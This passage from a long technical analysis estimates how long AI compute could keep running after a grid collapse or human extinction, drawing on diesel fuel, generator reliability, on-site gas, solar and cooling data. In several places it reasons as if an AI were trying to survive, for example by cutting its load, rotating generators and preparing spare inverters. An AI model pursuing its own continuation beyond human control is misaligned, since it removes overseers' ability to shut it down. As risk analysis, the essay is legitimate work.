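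At each step, someone may have to find out why a switch opened or whether a line is damaged. Delay makes the job harder because the batteries that operate a substation's switches typically last for hours, and once they run out, crews have to bring power to the substation.

After the Iberian blackout, restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, with full staff and a working French grid next door. Spain's grid operator had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m. the next day (Red Eléctrica, 2025). heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some of the plants meant for a black start failed to start, and that grid operators had trouble communicating with one another and with large customers. Some lines also tripped repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest. An AI could send some of the necessary commands over any communication links that still had power, but it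 would need robots to inspect a line or recharge a substation. If everyone is gone, a grid that goes down will almost certainly stay down.

### How long grid power lasts under each trigger

If everyone disappears at once, most large grids will probably fail within a few hours to three days. A grid could fail within hours if the first large change in demand sets off a cascade. It would last three days only if the pipelines held their pressure and no critical equipment tripped. Una's estimate of one day is still a sensible middle guess. The other ranges in the table are also judgments. The range for a loss of parts is the least certain, because it depends on how many spare transformers and turbine parts utilities hold and how much they can repair.

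| Trigger | How long the grid supplies power |
|---|---|
| Grid lost, people alive | Not at all at first; back in about half a day to a few days if the equipment is intact, or weeks to months if crews have to replace large transformers |
| Parts supply lost, grid up | Probably years, with more and more local outages; one to six months where the grid relies on coal and deliveries stop too |
| Data-center staff absent, grid and suppliers up | As long as normal, though a voltage dip can move a site onto its generators |
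| All at once | A few hours to three days in most regions; days to weeks on a rare hydroelectric island |

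## Batteries and diesel generators

Once the grid fails, a data center's stored diesel usually lasts half a day to three days at full load, which largely determines how long half of AI compute keeps running. Well-maintained generators usually outlast their fuel, but neglected ones can break down before it runs out.

### The first minute

When grid power fails, the UPS takes over immediately. Its batteries typically cover outages of less than 15 minutes, according to *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security* (Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket, 2020), a study of backup power on American military bases. Meanwhile, the site's controls start the generators. NFPA 110, an American standard for emergency power, requires a generator to start within 10 seconds and reach full load within 60, according to the textbook chapter *Diesel Generators*. Data centers usually require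 start-up within 10 to 30 seconds, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical. Generators that share a load also have to match one another's voltage and frequency before they connect. Chillers often have no battery backup, so cooling can pause during the switch to generators.

Fifteen minutes of UPS power is plenty of time for the generators to start. If they fail to start, a technician can replace a dead starter battery or throw a switch by hand, but at an abandoned site the chips stop when the UPS runs down. Cutting the load would delay that, since a UPS that lasts 10 minutes at full load should last at least 100 minutes at a tenth of it, but the extra time is useful only if something can fix the generators.

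### How much fuel a site keeps

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers in four tiers, requires at least 12 hours of stored fuel at every tier. Mission Critical reported that the rule came from a committee of 29 data-center owners. The fuel must last 12 hours at "N" capacity, where N is the number of generators needed to carry the full design load. A site running at half that load would get about a day from the same tanks.

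*Diesel Generators* reports that commercial data centers often plan for 72 hours of fuel or more. The American electrical code requires 72 hours for emergency-response and public-safety facilities, but not for commercial data centers. The National Institutes of Health recommends 24 to 48 hours for medical and research buildings. A day's fuel fits in a "belly tank" underneath the generator, according to *The Reality of Replacing Diesel Generators with Natural Gas, Energy Storage*, a paper by Wiryawan and Baumann for the equipment maker Schneider Electric.

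Fuel autonomy is easy to calculate:

hours = *V* / (*c* × *P*)

where *V* is the stored fuel in gallons, *P* is the load in megawatts, and *c* is the number of gallons burned per megawatt-hour. Wiryawan and Baumann put *c* at about 70, or 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt load then burns 7,000 gallons an hour, and 48 hours of fuel comes to 336,000 gallons. *Diesel Generators* gives a range of 65 to 80 gallons per megawatt-hour, so the same tanks might last anywhere from 42 to 52 hours. A gigawatt site would need 3.36 million gallons for its 48 hours, enough to fill about five Olympic swimming pools.

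If the 100-megawatt site cut its load to 10 megawatts as soon as the grid failed, its 336,000 gallons would in theory last 480 hours, or 20 days. To get close to that, it would have to switch off most of its generators. If it had 50 generators rated at 2 megawatts each and kept them all running, each would carry a tenth of its capacity, which wastes fuel and wears the engines faster. Matuseski's *Data Center Continuous (DCC) Ratings*, a paper for the generator maker Cummins, recommends, as a rule of thumb, running an engine above 30% of its maximum power. Below that, the exhaust is too cool to burn off most of the soot, which can wear the valves and damage the turbocharger. Seven generators at about 70% load could supply the 10 megawatts.

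However, if every generator has its own tank, those seven would empty theirs in about 67 hours while the other 43 tanks stayed full. The site would then have to run the remaining generators, seven at a time. Automatic controls can start, stop and synchronize generators without staff, so the site could do this if its wiring let any generator supply the racks still in use. If each generator can supply only its own hall, the AI would have to move from hall to hall as the tanks emptied.

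Most outages end within hours, so a site would have little reason to cut its load unless someone, or the AI itself, recognized that this one would last longer. If that took a day at full load, half the fuel would be gone, and the rest would last 10 days at a tenth of the load. Lighting, controls and some pumps draw the same power however many chips are on, so a tenth of the power would run fewer than a tenth of the chips.

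### Refueling by truck

If people are still alive, fuel trucks can keep the generators running longer. Our 100-megawatt site would need 168,000 gallons a day at full load. Holmberg, in *Fuel Resiliency Demands More Than Just a Fuel Supplier*, considers a hypothetical campus with more than 60 generators and about the same consumption. Data centers usually take deliveries from pump trucks, which hold 4,000 gallons and fill the tanks one at a time. A truck can pump 60 to 100 gallons a minute, but delays from hoses, gates and tight roadways might limit it to 2,000 gallons an hour. At that rate, at least four trucks would have to work continuously. Allowing for return trips and legal limits on drivers' hours, Holmberg estimates that the campus might need 18 to 24 trucks in rotation.

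Larger tankers carry 7,500 gallons and make up most of the available fleet. They can unload in 35 minutes, so 22 or 23 deliveries a day would be enough, but they need a central unloading point, which most data centers don't have. According to a BNP Media course, designers have been moving away from large underground tanks toward generators in separate enclosures, which are cheaper to build but harder to refuel. Holmberg works for a company that sells fuel systems to data centers, so he has an interest in making trucks look inadequate, but the arithmetic is sound. A regional blackout would make the problem worse because every other site and hospital would want the same trucks. Wiryawan and Baumann also warn that diesel can be hard to get after a natural disaster, even for operators with several delivery contracts.

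Holmberg describes a real case in which a local outage forced a large, unnamed campus to run on its generators for an extended period. The first emergency fuel deliveries took much longer than expected, and many tanks fell to half full or lower. Some tanks couldn't accept fuel quickly, so crews pumped it from one truck to another on site. Nobody could see all the tank levels in one place, and full trucks waited for directions while generators ran low on fuel. The campus never lost power, but only because people worked around each of these problems.

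Something similar happened in New York during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Floodwater disabled the pumps that sent diesel up from the basement of 75 Broad Street, so staff and customers of the hosting company Peer 1 carried fuel up 17 flights of stairs in buckets. In both cases fuel delivery failed before the engines did. Without people to carry fuel, Peer 1's servers would have stopped once the supply upstairs ran out, even with diesel left in the basement.

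An American military base typically stores enough diesel centrally for two to seven days, according to Marqusee and colleagues, but it needs people and vehicles to distribute the fuel to individual generators. Without people, most of that fuel would not reach the generators.

### The price shock and the January order

War in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40% in the United States and up to 80% elsewhere by April 2026, according to the Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Higher prices alone probably have little effect on the lag. At $4 a gallon, 336,000 gallons costs about $1.3 million, and a 40% increase adds roughly $540,000, which is trivial next to the cost of the chips in a 100-megawatt site. A physical shortage would matter much more, because operators might be unable to refill their tanks after tests and short outages,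 and a long outage could then begin with the tanks half empty.

Governments can also draw on this fuel before a grid fails. In late January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern crossed the United States, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorized PJM, the Texas grid operator ERCOT and the utility Duke Energy to tell data centers and other large customers to turn on their backup generators (Luke and Harrison, 2026, *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm*). Wright said such generators could produce 35 gigawatts.

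At 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, generating 35 gigawatts would take almost 59 million gallons of diesel a day. That is close to 5% of the world's daily diesel consumption in 2018, by the figure Wiryawan and Baumann quote, so trucks would struggle to keep all those tanks supplied for long. Running the generators may well save a strained grid, but if the grid fails anyway, the data centers will already have burned some of the diesel they need for the blackout.

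### How often generators break down

The best evidence on breakdowns comes from a study by Marqusee and colleagues, published by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory. They argue that the usual industry statistics are misleading. These count failures per year of ownership, but an emergency generator is switched off for nearly all of the year. In one Army database, generators average 31,497 hours between failures, including idle time. If all of those hours were mistaken for running time, a generator would appear to have a 99% chance of running for two weeks without failing.

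NREL counts only the hours when a generator is running. The probability that one still works *t* hours into an outage is

*S*(*t*) = *A* × (1 − *F*) × e^(−*t*/*m*)

Here *A* is the probability that the generator is in service when the grid fails, *F* is the probability that it then fails to start, and *m* is its mean time to failure while running. The exponential term assumes a constant failure rate, which is reasonable for a machine that is neither brand new nor near the end of its life. Marqusee and colleagues also assume that nobody repairs a broken generator during the outage, which would be exactly right if the collapse killed everyone. If people survived, they could attempt repairs, but these take 37 hours on average even in normal times, and parts and mechanics would be harder to find during a long blackout.

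For well-maintained generators they used the maintenance logs of 239 machines, which a doctoral student named Fehr had collected with support from the US Navy. The logs gave an *m* of 1,662 hours, an *F* of 0.13% and an *A* of 99.98%. Two weeks is 336 hours, so

*S*(336) = 0.9998 × 0.9987 × e^(−336/1,662) ≈ 0.82

which they report as about 80%. The uncertainty in the data gives a range of 75% to 87%. The same 80% appears in a journal article, *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*.

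A later NREL report, *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems* (Marqusee and Stringer, 2023), lowered the estimate by adding records from PowerSecure, which operates a large fleet of standby generators. These records covered about four times as many generator-years as Fehr's logs and gave a mean time to failure of 942 hours. Combining the two sources gave about 1,100 hours, which is a better estimate than the earlier one because it uses much more data. At that rate, with 0.94% of starts failing and 99.5% availability, a single generator has a 73% chance of starting and running for two weeks.

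Poor maintenance matters far more than the difference between these two estimates. A study of 147 neglected generators in Hong Kong found a mean time to failure of 61 hours. A generator like that has about an 80% chance of lasting 12 hours and is more likely than not to fail within two days. The mean for backup generators at American nuclear plants was in between, at 636 hours, but many of them are much larger than the generators in the other studies.

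All these estimates are less reliable for long outages. Emergency generators usually run for less than 100 hours a year, so the 1,100 hours comes largely from adding up many short runs. Probably few of the machines ever ran for two weeks without stopping. The 73% therefore depends on the assumption that an engine is no more likely to fail in its 300th consecutive hour than in its third.

*Diesel Generators* gives a much higher range for machines that run continuously, 6,000 to 15,000 hours between failures, but cites no data for it. A site with 50 generators running would have a failure about every 22 hours on NREL's figure, and every 200 hours if each generator averaged 10,000 hours between failures. NREL's figure is safer to use for emergency generators.

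Even on NREL's figure, fuel is usually the tighter limit. A well-maintained generator has a 94% chance of lasting 48 hours and a 92% chance of lasting 72, by which time most sites would have emptied their tanks. If fuel kept arriving but nobody repaired anything, half the generators would be out of action after about a month. (Large gas generators and solar arrays go longer between failures in the same report.)

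### When generators share the load

A site can survive some failures if its generators supply a common network and it has more of them than it needs. Suppose it has *n* generators, each with probability *S* of lasting the whole outage, and needs *k* of them. If failures are independent, the chance that at least *k* survive is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *S*^*i* × (1 − *S*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

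where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* generators from *n*. Take a site that needs eight of its ten generators for two weeks, with *S* = 0.8. The chances of exactly eight, nine and ten surviving are 0.302, 0.268 and 0.107, so the site has a 68% chance of keeping its full load. The table gives other cases.

| Generators needed, out of ten | If each has an 80% chance of lasting | If each has a 73% chance of lasting |
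|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 4% |
| 8 | 68% | 47% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Cutting the load so that it needs five generators instead of eight makes two weeks of operation nearly certain rather than doubtful, provided the fuel lasts.

Marqusee and colleagues found even larger gains from sharing generators on modeled military bases. One base had a peak load of 10 megawatts and 15 shared generators, one more than it needed to meet that load. It had a 90% to 98% chance of supplying all its critical buildings for two weeks. With a separate generator for each of the 80 buildings, the chance that every building kept power was practically zero. A peer-reviewed version of this work, *Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems* (2021), puts the chances at 93% or more with sharing and 20% or less without.

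These results are probably too favorable for an AI site. By the formula above, a base that needed 14 of its 15 generators the whole time would have only a 17% chance of lasting two weeks. The model base does much better because its load is usually far below the peak, which leaves at least five generators spare for more than 80% of the year. A data center that keeps its chips busy day and night has much less spare generator capacity, unless it switches some of the chips off.

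The formula also omits common-cause failures. One delivery of contaminated diesel could clog the filters on every engine, and a flood or a faulty controller could stop them all at once. Marqusee and colleagues leave out flooding, fuel supply and faults in a base's own wiring because these depend on the site. The 99.99% in the bottom row is too high for any real site because a shared fault would be much more likely than ten separate breakdowns.

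Breakdowns matter less if a site cuts its load and runs its generators in turn. In the 20-day example, each generator runs for only about 67 hours. Based on NREL's figures, around 6% would fail before emptying their tanks, and the site would lose roughly one of the 20 days because the fuel left beside the broken generators would go unused. If the generators were as neglected as those in Hong Kong, it would lose about eight days.

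### Oil, filters and old fuel

An engine that runs for weeks needs servicing. Manufacturers commonly recommend changing the oil and filters every 250 to 500 running hours, which is 10 to 21 days of continuous use. Engines can run past that point, but the oil gets dirtier and its level falls as the engine burns some of it. Many engines shut down automatically when the oil pressure drops too low. Most sites would run out of diesel before then. Missed servicing could limit how long a site runs if mechanics stop coming while fuel is still being delivered, or if the site cuts its load and keeps running the same few engines.

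Diesel can go bad before it is used. Water collects in the tank and lets microbes grow, and the resulting sludge may not clog a filter until the engine draws heavily on the tank. Untreated diesel typically keeps for six months to a year, though treatment and regular filtering can extend this considerably. Decay after the collapse would hardly affect a data center that burned its fuel within days, but it would matter a lot for a single machine with a small generator and a very large tank, where a ten-year supply of diesel might be unusable after two years.

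The engine itself lasts much longer. According to *Diesel Generators*, a well-maintained one can run for up to 40,000 hours (more than four years of running time) before a major overhaul. But it needs about a week of maintenance a year when it runs continuously.

Standby generators can keep running past the hours in their manufacturers' ratings. The international standard for these ratings recommends no more than 200 hours of standby use a year, or a little over eight days. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets in Tier III and Tier IV* (2013) quotes Uptime's rule that generators at sites in its top two tiers must have no "limitation on consecutive hours of operation" at the load they are meant to carry.

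Emissions controls can stop an engine. According to Cummins, generators certified to Tier 4, an American emissions standard unrelated to Uptime's tiers, have to shut down if their emissions go out of compliance. Many of them clean their exhaust with a urea solution from a separate tank, so unless the site has an emergency override, a generator might run out of urea and stop with plenty of diesel left.

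### Wear from AI load swings

AI training strains power equipment in a way that the generators in NREL's data probably never experienced. Thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so a site's power demand can jump and fall within a fraction of a second. Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts for the Bloomberg article *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, and almost all of them said the physical stresses were evident. One executive said demand can briefly exceed a site's design capacity by 50%.

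Batteries meant to smooth out power swings sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks. Cranks broke off small gas engines, and one person told Malik that gas turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Someone involved in financing data centers said some were running only about 80% of the time.

None of Malik's examples of broken engines involves diesel, but that may only be because emergency diesels run so little. A group of them would absorb the swings poorly because they store little energy in their rotation. *Diesel Generators* gives them a typical *H* of 0.5 to 0.6 seconds, compared with the 4 seconds assumed for a whole grid in the earlier example. If 100 megawatts of such generators suddenly lost 20 megawatts of load, their frequency would begin to rise at about 11 hertz per second. The governors would have to cut the fuel almost immediately to keep the generators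 from tripping.

Worn batteries could shut down the compute even earlier. If a site uses the same batteries to smooth power and to run its UPS, a worn set might fail before the generators start.

An AI that controlled its own workload could avoid most of this strain by stopping training when the grid failed. Running a finished model also draws varying amounts of power, but the chips don't all have to speed up and slow down together. Some operators instead smooth out training's power demand by giving the GPUs meaningless calculations during the pauses. On diesel, those calculations would burn fuel the site might not be able to replace.

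## Sites with their own power plants

If everyone disappeared, a data center with its own gas plant would probably run for two days to a week at full load, only a few days longer than an ordinary site with diesel generators. The plant's generators could run for months if gas kept arriving, but the pipelines that supply it need people and electricity. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, but the big AI sites that generate their own power in 2026 burn gas.

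### How many AI sites generate their own power

*Bypassing the Grid*, by Michael Thomas, uses permits, company filings and satellite images to identify 59 American data centers that plan to generate their own power. Thomas runs Cleanview, a company that tracks power and data-center projects. The planned plants total about 90 gigawatts, and the 59 sites make up more than a quarter of all planned data-center capacity in the United States.

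By mid-2026, only about 2 gigawatts of on-site power were operating, at four sites. xAI's Colossus 1 and 2 near Memphis had 1,498 megawatts of gas turbines, Stargate Abilene had 360 megawatts, and a Vantage Data Centers site in Sterling, Virginia, had 132. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) also puts on-site gas power at data centers worldwide at 2 gigawatts, with 114 gigawatts planned.

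Two gigawatts is probably less than a tenth of the world's AI capacity, so these plants can't yet change the lag for half the fleet, and they may not be able to for a while. Thomas expects about 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 a year later, but 60% of the planned capacity is still just announcements and early plans.

Some of these sites also depend on the grid. Colossus 1 started without a grid connection but now has one, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the computers at Abilene alone can draw 824 megawatts. The site's 360 megawatts of turbines could supply at most 44% of that, and less after powering the cooling. That should still be enough to run one large cluster, because Epoch AI estimates that the whole site has compute equal to about a million H100s (an older Nvidia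 chip).

Utilities usually buy very large gas turbines, but new orders may not be delivered until the early 2030s. Data-center developers have therefore turned to smaller machines they can get sooner, including turbines on truck trailers, turbines derived from jet engines, piston engines and fuel cells. Thomas warns that few of these were designed to run almost nonstop for years. But having many small machines does help a site survive breakdowns. If one of twenty 20-megawatt turbines fails, the site loses 5% of its power, rather than all of it as it would with a single 400-megawatt turbine.

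### Reliability problems in 2026

The Vantage site in Virginia has no grid connection. It has eight 16.5-megawatt turbines for 96 megawatts of computers, plus 51 diesel generators, according to Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*. On July 16, 2026, its main power supply failed, and the diesels ran for almost 24 hours (Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center’s Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*). Axios reports that the turbines were knocked offline.

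Neither article gives a cause, but a shared fault is far more likely than eight separate breakdowns on the same day. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that the turbines began powering the site in September 2025, so the whole plant failed within about ten months. One failure isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that spare turbines offer limited protection.

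At an abandoned site, the diesels would have run out of fuel and the chips would have stopped, even with plenty of gas in the pipeline. Two of Vantage's diesels are meant to restart the turbines after a complete shutdown. But a restart works only if the fault has cleared, and nobody would be there to check.

Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says that the Abilene site went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Tom's Hardware describes a multi-day outage in which winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling in several buildings. A site's chips can evidently stop running while its power plant still has fuel.

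Developers may accept such interruptions because training can resume from a saved copy, as Thomas points out. But customers using a finished model notice an outage immediately. An AI trying to survive might also tolerate a pause if something could switch the site back on.

### How long the gas keeps flowing

A processing plant removes water and other substances from the gas that comes out of a well. Compressor stations then push the gas along large transmission pipelines, typically with a station every hundred kilometers or so to make up for pressure lost to friction. Many compressors run on gas from the pipeline, and others use electric motors. Processing plants usually need electricity too, and even gas-driven compressors need some for their controls. Local distribution networks depend less on the grid, according to the NREL study *A Comparison of Fuel Choice for Backup Generators* (Ericson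 and Olis, 2019).

Sites generally can't store gas the way they store diesel. If the compressors stop, a site has only the gas already in the pipe, and it can use that gas only until the pressure gets too low for its machines. A rough formula for the running time is

hours = *V* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *q* × *η* / *P*

where *V* is the pipe's volume in cubic meters, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the starting pressure and the lowest usable pressure, in atmospheres. *q* is the heat in a cubic meter of gas at normal pressure, about 10 kilowatt-hours. *η* is the fraction of that heat the plant turns into electricity, and *P* is the load in kilowatts.

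Suppose a site has 100 kilometers of pipe to itself, 90 centimeters across, which gives a volume of about 63,600 cubic meters. Its turbines are 35% efficient and can use the gas until the pressure has fallen from 60 atmospheres to 30. A 100-megawatt site could then run for

63,600 × 30 × 10 × 0.35 / 100,000 ≈ 67 hours

or a little under three days. A gigawatt site would use up the same gas in less than seven hours.

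Piston engines and fuel cells can run longer than turbines because they accept gas at much lower pressure. If an engine plant with 40% efficiency could draw the pipe down to 2 atmospheres, the 100-megawatt site could run for about six days. Cutting its load to a tenth would extend that to two months, if the engines lasted.

These times assume that nobody else uses the pipe. Most pipelines have many customers, which is one reason to take seriously Una's estimate that pipelines would hold their pressure for one to three days without people. But demand would fall sharply once the grid went down, because most gas power plants would trip and most home furnaces need electricity for their fans. The remaining gas would then last longer for a site still running. However, automatic valves could cut the site off early, since many close when the pressure drops quickly.

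### The Texas freeze of February 2021

In Texas, a gas shortage and a power shortage made each other worse. The cold froze wells and processing equipment, and the state's gas production fell by almost half. Some power plants ran short of fuel, but frozen equipment at the plants was a bigger problem.

Utilities then cut off customers to save the grid, including gas facilities whose owners hadn't registered them as critical. Those facilities stopped producing or moving gas, which left the power plants with even less fuel. People ended this cycle within days by restoring power and thawing equipment. After a permanent grid failure with nobody left, the electric compressors and processing plants would stay off.

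Ericson and Olis had been more optimistic about gas supplies two years earlier. Their data included Hurricane Harvey, in which about 306,000 customers lost electricity but only two lost gas. In a 2011 freeze in the Southwest, 4.4 million lost electricity and 50,000 lost gas. For power outages longer than 36 hours, they assumed a 1.5% chance that the gas would also fail, and thought even that was probably too high.

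That 1.5% is reasonable for a supermarket's backup generator during a hurricane, which is the kind of case they were studying. It doesn't carry over to a collapse. In all of these disasters the rest of the country still had electricity, and crews could keep the transmission pipelines working. A site that burns hundreds of megawatts of gas also resembles a power plant more than a supermarket. Ericson and Olis explain that large gas plants mostly buy cheaper contracts that let the supplier cut them off first when gas is short. (Enchanted Rock, which is building a gas plant with 813 small generators for Meta in El Paso, paid for the study, though its authors are careful to call their results uncertain.)

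### How long the machines last

If gas keeps flowing, the engines and turbines limit how long the site can run. The table below lists mean times to failure from Marqusee and Stringer. The last column multiplies them by 0.69 to show when half of a large group of machines would have failed if nobody repaired them.

| Equipment | Mean time to failure, in hours | Half have failed after |
|---|---|---|
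| Gas engine under 800 kilowatts | 920 | 27 days |
| Gas engine over 800 kilowatts | 2,300 | 66 days |
| Gas turbine under 5 megawatts | 1,040 | 30 days |
| Gas turbine over 5 megawatts | 3,250 | 94 days |
| Solar inverter (large central type) | 13,500 | 13 months |
| Lithium-ion battery system | More than 10,000 | More than 9 months |

The evidence for the gas figures is limited. Most of the records come from a collection effort that Oak Ridge National Laboratory sponsored between 2000 and 2002, and they cover only about 36 combined years of operation for the larger engines and 90 for the larger turbines. The largest turbines in the data produced 20 megawatts. Vantage's turbines are no larger than that, but Abilene's produce about 36 megawatts each.

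If a site like Vantage's needs seven of its eight turbines to carry its full load, and the turbines fail independently, it falls short when the second one fails, on average after 3,250 × (1/8 + 1/7) ≈ 870 hours, or about five weeks. If it cut its load so that four turbines were enough, it could run for about four months. The last turbine would run for about a year on average, and its 16.5 megawatts would power far more than one copy of an AI. One plant-wide trip like the one in July would cut all of these times short.

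Meta's El Paso plant will use generators of 450 kilowatts each, which belong in the first row of the table. With all 813 running, one would fail about every 68 minutes, and half would have failed within four weeks. The plant would lose power gradually, so an AI could keep reducing its power use to match.

These calculations leave out maintenance. In the Oak Ridge data, the larger engines had maintenance about every 26 days, but they ran only 41% of the time, so the interval was roughly 260 running hours. An unattended engine running nonstop would reach that in eleven days and be overdue for service long before half the engines in its group had failed. The larger turbines ran about 3,200 hours between maintenance stops, which is more than four months of nonstop operation. There is little evidence on how quickly gas machines would wear out without maintenance, but the neglected diesels in Hong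 Kong failed many times sooner than well-kept ones.

Fuel cells are harder to judge. They turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. The cells have no moving parts but degrade over several years of use, and the blowers and fuel-cleaning equipment around them can fail sooner. Marqusee and Stringer left fuel cells out, along with other technologies that are rarely used for backup, immature or short of data. Oracle plans up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells at Project Jupiter in New Mexico, but the state blocked the pipeline that would have supplied the gas.

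### A dam or a reactor next door

A hydroelectric plant could supply a neighboring data center by islanding only if switches disconnected both from the grid but left them connected to each other. The plant's controls would also have to hold the frequency steady without the grid, which would be easier if the data center avoided large swings in its load. The island might then power the site for days or weeks.

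Islanding is much harder for a reactor. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses the grid and has only a 100-megawatt data center left to supply, it has to cut its electrical output by 90% within seconds, usually by sending steam around the turbine to the condenser, and then run steadily at very low power. Some plants can do this, particularly in Europe, but many American reactors would shut down. They rely on the grid to power safety equipment, and their operating rules require them to shut down if they lose that connection for long. After a collapse, no operators would be there to follow those rules, but the automatic shutdown systems would still work.

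Most deals between AI companies and nuclear plants wouldn't keep data centers running if the grid failed. Meta, for example, has an agreement for 2.1 gigawatts from nuclear plants that the power company Vistra already owns. Under such contracts, the customer normally pays for electricity delivered over the grid, so the data center would lose power even if the reactor kept running.

### Solar panels and batteries

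A server that draws 10 kilowatts, including cooling, uses 240 kilowatt-hours a day. Solar engineers measure a day's sunlight in full-sun hours, each equal to the energy from one hour of midday-strength sun. With four full-sun hours a day, the server needs 240 / 4 = 60 kilowatts of panels, which cover about 300 square meters, slightly more than a tennis court. Storing a day's worth of electricity takes 240 kilowatt-hours of batteries, about as much as three or four electric cars hold.

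Energy losses and bad weather increase the array and storage needed. If a quarter of the energy is lost on the way to the server, the array must be 80 kilowatts. Where winter days have only two full-sun hours, that doubles to 160 kilowatts. Running through three dark days in a row would take 720 kilowatt-hours of storage, unless the server could pause.

A 100-megawatt site needs 10,000 times as much of everything. Before losses, that means 600 megawatts of panels with 3 square kilometers of surface, plus 2,400 megawatt-hours of storage. Meta's planned site in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have 176 Tesla battery containers holding 678 megawatt-hours in total, so the solar site would need more than 600 such containers. The Bowling Green batteries will work alongside a 350-megawatt gas plant and could replace it for only about two hours.

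Whether solar power can carry an AI through a collapse depends mostly on the survival level. One machine needs an array that fits on a large roof, while a large cluster needs one of a size that nobody seems to have built for an AI site yet. According to Thomas, developers often promise clean energy but almost always build gas power first. Project Jupiter has committed to 500 megawatts of renewable power by 2028. If that were all solar, it would average about 83 megawatts, or 3% of what the planned fuel cells can produce.

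### NREL's comparison with diesel

NREL compared solar power and long-duration storage with diesel generators for American military sites, as reported in pv magazine's *Solar-plus-storage outperforms diesel in US military survival analysis*. The solar systems had a better than 95% chance of lasting through a 14-day outage, compared with about 80% for diesel. The 80% matches NREL's older estimate for a single well-maintained generator with unlimited fuel. Most data centers would run out of fuel within three days, so that figure is probably too high for their generators.

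It may also be too favorable to solar, because the storage technology was only ready for field tests. That version returned 38% of the energy put into it. If our server drew two-thirds of its power from such storage, it would need about 125 kilowatts of panels instead of 60.

Marqusee, Becker and Ericson (2021), in *Resilience and economics of microgrids*, studied a more ordinary mix of solar panels, batteries and diesel generators at sites in California, Maryland and New Mexico. They found that adding solar panels and batteries to diesel generators could lower the cost of a site's power and make it more reliable during grid outages. They estimate that large solar arrays are in working order more than 99% of the time, so cloud and darkness affect the supply far more than breakdowns do.

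That holds for the week or two they were interested in. Over longer periods the inverters matter more. They account for 94% of hardware faults at large solar plants, according to data that Marqusee and Stringer cite. Their report gives a mean time to failure of up to 300,000 hours, or 34 years, for an array with several central inverters, where failure means that the array produces no power at all. Without repairs, half of its inverters would fail in about 13 months, which would halve its output.

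The panels fail far less often. Marqusee and Stringer report an average of one failure every 28.6 million hours of panel operation, or over 3,000 years. This figure measures how rarely panels fail during their normal life, not how long that life is.

A single server with one inverter and one battery stops when either fails. The combined mean time to failure is 1 / (1/13,500 + 1/10,000) ≈ 5,700 hours, or about eight months. This estimate is rough because small inverters are probably more reliable than large central ones, and Marqusee and Stringer describe their battery figure as a minimum and only rough guidance. An AI like the one Byrnes imagined could keep its solar-powered machine running longer by preparing several inverters and batteries that take over automatically. Five sets used one after another would last a little over three years on average, if the idle ones didn't deteriorate.

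## Cooling and water

A chip that loses its cooling can stop within a minute, even if it still has power. If the cooling comes back, a closed system could probably run for months without people, but a site that evaporates water might have only enough water for a day or two.

### How fast chips overheat

When cooling stops, the chips' heat goes into whatever surrounds them. The time until that gets too hot, which engineers call thermal ride-through, is roughly

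*t* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T* / *P*

where *m* is the mass absorbing the heat in kilograms, and *c* is its specific heat, the kilojoules needed to warm one kilogram by 1°C. Δ*T* is the temperature rise the equipment can tolerate, and *P* is the heat output in kilowatts.

Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, model an air-cooled room with 400 kilowatts of servers in racks of 4 kilowatts each. It measures 30 by 24 by 4 meters, so it holds about 3,460 kilograms of air, which has a specific heat of about 1. The air alone would warm by 10°C in

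3,460 × 1 × 10 / 400 ≈ 86 seconds

or about 7°C a minute. Lin and colleagues say the rise could easily reach 5°C a minute or more at first. It then slows down because metal and walls absorb heat too. The room's 100 racks weigh 545 kilograms each and can hold about eight times as much heat as the air. In a simulation of a much smaller room with the same heat load, the air alone would have warmed by 10°C in about eight seconds, but it took around five minutes for the whole room to become too hot.

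AI racks have far less metal for each kilowatt. In McKinsey's *The AI infrastructure of the future*, Chase Lochmiller, who runs the data-center builder Crusoe, says they draw up to 140 kilowatts. Lenovo lists one version of Nvidia's NVL72 at 136 kilowatts, of which liquid removes 118 and air the other 18. Suppose the rack's share of the coolant is 200 kilograms, with a specific heat of 3.9. If the pumps keep running but the outdoor equipment stops removing heat, the coolant warms by 10°C in

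200 × 3.9 × 10 / 118 ≈ 66 seconds

The server maker QCT (2025) lists 45°C as the maximum temperature for coolant entering an NVL72. A loop that normally supplies coolant at 35°C could reach that limit about a minute after it loses cooling.

If the pumps stop, most of that coolant can't absorb heat from the chips because it isn't next to them. A 1.2-kilowatt GPU might have half a kilogram of copper and 50 grams of coolant next to it, and together these would warm by 30°C in about ten seconds. Heavier equipment takes a little longer to heat up. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the same formula to a 25-kilogram, 5-kilowatt computer module for use in space, and finds that it would use up a 25°C margin in about a minute.

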